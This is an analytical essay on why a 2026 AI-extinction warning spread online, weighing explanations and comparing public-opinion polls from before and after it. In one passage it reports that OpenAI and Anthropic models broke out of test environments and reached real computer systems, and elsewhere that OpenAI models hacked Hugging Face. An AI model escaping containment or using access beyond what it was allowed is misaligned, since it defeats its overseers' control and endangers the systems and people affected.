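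Views are also a poor measure of influence. Hinton gave his warning to the New York Times, so it has no view count, but people were still citing it three years later. YouGov (2023) found a 10-point increase that year in the share of Britons who named AI among the most likely causes of human extinction. Hinton's warning can't explain all of that increase, because ChatGPT had recently become famous and other scientists had issued warnings too. Still, concern about extinction can evidently become more prominent without a viral post.

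### Why this one spread

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the fight over data centers had prepared the audience. When Hinton left Google, few people had any quarrel with the AI industry. By September 2026, 77% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey worried about higher electricity rates, and 64% thought it was not a good thing to build data centers rapidly. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania had both welcomed the industry and then moved to restrict it.

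Someone who already distrusts AI companies, perhaps over an electricity bill, may readily believe that the companies are risking everyone's lives with rogue superintelligence, even though the two issues have little to do with each other. This is plausible because one worry about AI usually went with others in the surveys and experiments.

The timing fits less well than it first appears, because a resentful audience was not enough to produce the same response to earlier warnings. Sharma resigned in February, when opinion on data centers began to turn. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed Americans between February 17 and March 20 and found that 49% opposed new data centers in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. The July letter came after months of further opposition, but Lichtenberg says none of the earlier warnings produced such an immediate response from both parties.

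The summer's accidents gave people another reason to listen. OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained access to real computer systems. Anyone who dismissed loss of control as science fiction now had to explain away actual cases. In Engagious' focus groups, an account of one of these incidents seemed to persuade people who had been unmoved by executives' warnings. But the July letter also followed OpenAI's announcement, so the accidents also don't explain why Coxon's thread spread so much further than the letter.

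Hubinger's support most clearly separates Coxon's thread from Sharma's. A departing employee might be bitter or mistaken, whereas Hubinger still worked at Anthropic and led research on the problem. He also gave a numerical estimate of the risk. Axios points out that in a laboratory, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for great uncertainty, but outside one it sounds like Boeing's head of safety giving the next generation of aircraft a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. But Hubinger probably doesn't account for most of the thread's early spread. Huamani's September 9 report, which doesn't mention him, already puts the thread at 100 million views. His estimate may have done more to keep the story in the news and make politicians take it seriously. Hourly view counts from before and after his post would help show how much he added to the spread.

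Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, attributes the alarm partly to the appeal of the story itself. He argues that fear is "the simplest story, the one people cannot look away from". He also argues that earlier warnings failed to spread because the public was not yet receptive. AI's growing abilities and the summer's accidents changed that, in his view, and Coxon happened to give the next warning. Lambert thinks the chance of complete extinction is too low to be worth discussing, and he regrets that the most extreme view of AI risk was the one that reached the public.

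The simplicity of fear might explain why a prediction of extinction spread further than warnings about cyberattacks, which Lambert takes more seriously. Extinction came last in the message tests by Trippenbach and colleagues, but those tests measured what would make people act, and people may pass on a frightening story without intending to act on it. Simplicity can't explain why this warning outdid earlier ones, though, because fear was just as simple in 2023.

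The thread's popularity could have attracted more attention to it, as theories of cascades predict. Lichtenberg notes that a cascade can make agreement look wider than it is. The 150 million views include people who came to mock the thread, so they are a poor measure of how many believed it. Lichtenberg also suggests that the "Overton window", the range of opinions that politicians can safely express, had widened. The two ideas can be combined. If many people already feared AI but thought they would sound foolish saying so, seeing others say it could make them willing to speak without changing what they believed.

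The remaining possible explanations are chance and publicity. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher who warns about AI, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day, by coincidence or design. Lambert suspects that Coxon also asked safety groups to share the thread, though he offers no proof. He calls the result "an opportunistic media coordination", not a mass political campaign, and thinks nobody involved expected it to go so far.

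Sharing multiplies small advantages, so luck or a slightly better launch could produce a difference of 150 times. Suppose two posts start with the same audience, but in every round of sharing one gains 29% more new viewers per existing viewer than the other. By the twentieth round, it will reach more than 150 times as many new people. A sympathetic audience, a well-timed interview or a favorable ranking by X's algorithm might provide that advantage.

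Five warnings are too few to separate these explanations, especially because several conditions changed together. The summer's accidents and the anger over data centers probably made an alarm of this size possible, since no earlier resignation followed both. Luck may have largely determined which post set it off.

### What people already believed

SmarterArticles argues that neither the warning nor the public's agreement with it was new. The best evidence is a survey of 1,770 Americans from October 2025, almost a year before Coxon resigned (Yahoo/YouGov, 2025). It asked how likely various predictions were to come true at some point in the future. For "AI will destroy humanity", 20% answered very likely and 34% somewhat likely (53% combined, because of rounding). For the prediction that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, the combined figure was 63%.

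These figures don't mean that most Americans had adopted the extinction narrative. In the same list, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so at least 24% of respondents expected AI both to stay below human intelligence and to become too intellectually advanced to control. Someone could reconcile those beliefs, but few believers in the extinction narrative would hold both. In addition, 60% of respondents thought AI would help to solve problems such as cancer and climate change. Asked about AI's effect on humanity, 47% expected it to be mostly negative, fewer than the 53% who thought AI would probably destroy humanity.

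The answer options explain part of that last gap. People could say "equally positive and negative" or "not sure" about AI's effect on humanity, but the results for the predictions show no such options. Someone with no opinion about the end of the world apparently had to choose between likely and unlikely. Many of the 53% may have expressed a general dislike of AI, or a vague sense that something could go badly wrong.

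People also kept using the technology they said they feared. Of those who had tried a chatbot, 85% found it at least somewhat helpful. The same combination had appeared in April 2023, when YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them.

Public opinion of AI was still getting worse shortly before the alarm. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Gallup found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Any rise in concern after September 8 could have been part of this trend rather than a response to the alarm.

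### The polls that followed

Public First, a London firm, surveyed 2,064 Americans online for Politico from September 13 to 15. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% called the destruction of humanity by AI "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Comparing these results with Yahoo's 2025 poll doesn't show which way opinion moved, because the questions were so different. The three answers add up to 63%, 10 points above Yahoo's 53%, but a person can see a moderate risk of something without thinking it likely. Without the moderate group, the total is 37%, 16 points below Yahoo's figure. The share who gave the strongest available answer was 20% in 2025 and 17% in 2026.

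The most useful comparison comes from Quinnipiac University, because it repeated a question. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on March 30, found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good. Exactly six months later, its second poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), put the figures at 53% and 34%. If the second sample was about as large as the first, the margin of error for the change is nearly five points, so the share expecting more harm is unlikely to have risen by more than about three points.

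In the second poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The March poll had no equivalent question, but 80% said they were concerned about AI in general. In both polls, 38% were "very concerned". People who were already uneasy about AI may have given much the same answer when asked about extinction.

The harm-or-good question is a weak measure here because it is about daily life. Someone who became convinced that AI would kill everyone in 2035 could still expect it to be useful at work next week. The result shows that the alarm didn't make people noticeably gloomier about AI in their own lives, but fear of extinction could still have risen a lot.

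In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). In May, an Economist/YouGov poll had already found 71% saying "too fast" (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

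| Subject | Before September 8 | After September 8 | Same question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in daily life | 55% expect more harm than good (Quinnipiac, March 2026) | 53% (Quinnipiac, September) | Yes |
| AI destroying humanity | 53% think it likely (Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025) | 63% see at least a moderate risk (Politico, September) | No |
| Pace of development | 71% say too fast (Economist/YouGov, May 2026) | 64% say too fast (AP-NORC, published in October) | Similar, but different pollsters |

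Only the middle row suggests an increase, and it compares the two least similar questions. YouGov's headlines gave a different impression. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a poll from September 18 to 21, and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared in the week of the warnings. The headlines may be right that concern was rising, but it had been rising for some time.

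The alarm doesn't seem to have created a new political divide either. In the September YouGov poll, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. In a March Quinnipiac poll, the shares "very concerned" about AI were, in the same order, 49%, 42% and 28%. The questions differ, but the gap between the parties existed before Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders were both expressing alarm.

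### What before and after cannot show

Comparing polls from before and after an event assumes that nothing else would have changed opinion in the meantime. Quinnipiac's figures show how misleading this assumption can be. The share of people expecting more harm than good from AI rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, or about one point a month. At that rate, it would have reached about 61% by the end of September. The actual figure was 53%, from which a careless analyst could conclude that the warning of human extinction had reassured people.

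There was also a lot of other AI news in the month of Coxon's thread. Elon Musk and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development, while President Trump dismissed the warnings. New details emerged about how OpenAI's models had behaved before they hacked Hugging Face. Candidates in the midterm elections argued about data centers. If fear of extinction did rise, any of these events could have contributed, as could coverage of the polls themselves.

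Asking people whether they had heard of Coxon would help a little, but those who follow AI news closely were probably more worried to begin with. Interviews with the same people in August and late September would be better, because they would show whether those who heard the warning changed more than similar people who missed it. Even then, people who had already begun to worry might have been more likely to notice the news.

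Like earlier surveys, these polls measure agreement much better than attention. Before the alarm, pollsters speaking to The Argument discussed what might make the public care more about AI, and one feared it would take a crisis. They compared AI to abortion, where polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular but not how much it would hurt Republicans. The alarm could have changed how much AI mattered to people without changing their opinion of it.

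The warnings of 2023 may have had a similar effect, making people think of AI sooner without making more of them afraid when a pollster asked. In Britain, more people began to pick AI when YouGov asked them for the most likely causes of extinction. In the United States, YouGov (2023) found in early April, a month before Hinton's resignation, that 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. In November, after Hinton and hundreds of others had issued warnings, YouGov (2023) asked the same question and got 43%. The countries and questions differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

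### One story or one more worry

Lambert fears that the episode will force people toward extremes, leaving little room for those who take AI's risks seriously but don't expect extinction. If he is right about the public, we would expect people who became concerned about human survival to have also adopted the rest of the extinction narrative, in which AI acts on its own and governments must stop its development.

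When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The question forced a choice, but combined with the 73% who were concerned about human survival, the result implies that at least a quarter of respondents had that concern but worried more about misuse. Misuse could also threaten human survival, but that is a different story from Coxon's.

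Most people also did not accept the remedy that MIRI and others attach to the extinction narrative. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. So at least 43% of respondents were concerned about survival but did not choose to stop. More people supported a pause in Politico's poll (48%), but the main alternative there was to carry on, which 31% chose. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, although most worried that AI would act on its own to harm people.

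Older worries remained strong. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job, and described self-driving trucks running on the highway day and night. Pew's October survey found that worry about schools and the environment had grown.

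The public doesn't seem to have accepted the main counter-story either, that AI leaders' warnings of human extinction are marketing. In Politico's poll, 26% thought so, while about half thought the leaders who gave these warnings believed what they said. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many people evidently think these leaders are sincere about the danger but don't trust them to handle it.

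A minority may well have accepted the extinction narrative in full. The 17% who called the destruction of humanity almost certain are the most likely to have done so, but Politico's question doesn't show whether they blamed rogue machines or whether they already held that view in August. Most people seem to have added extinction to their existing worries about jobs and misuse and their distrust of AI companies.

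How long it will stay on the list is uncertain. Comparison with the 2023 figures suggests that such concern can fade. By late 2024, only 36% of Americans were worried that AI would end the human race, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. That survey had a smaller sample and may have come from a different pollster, so the true decline since 2023 could be smaller. The polls from September and October 2026 came too soon after Coxon's thread to show whether concern will fade again.
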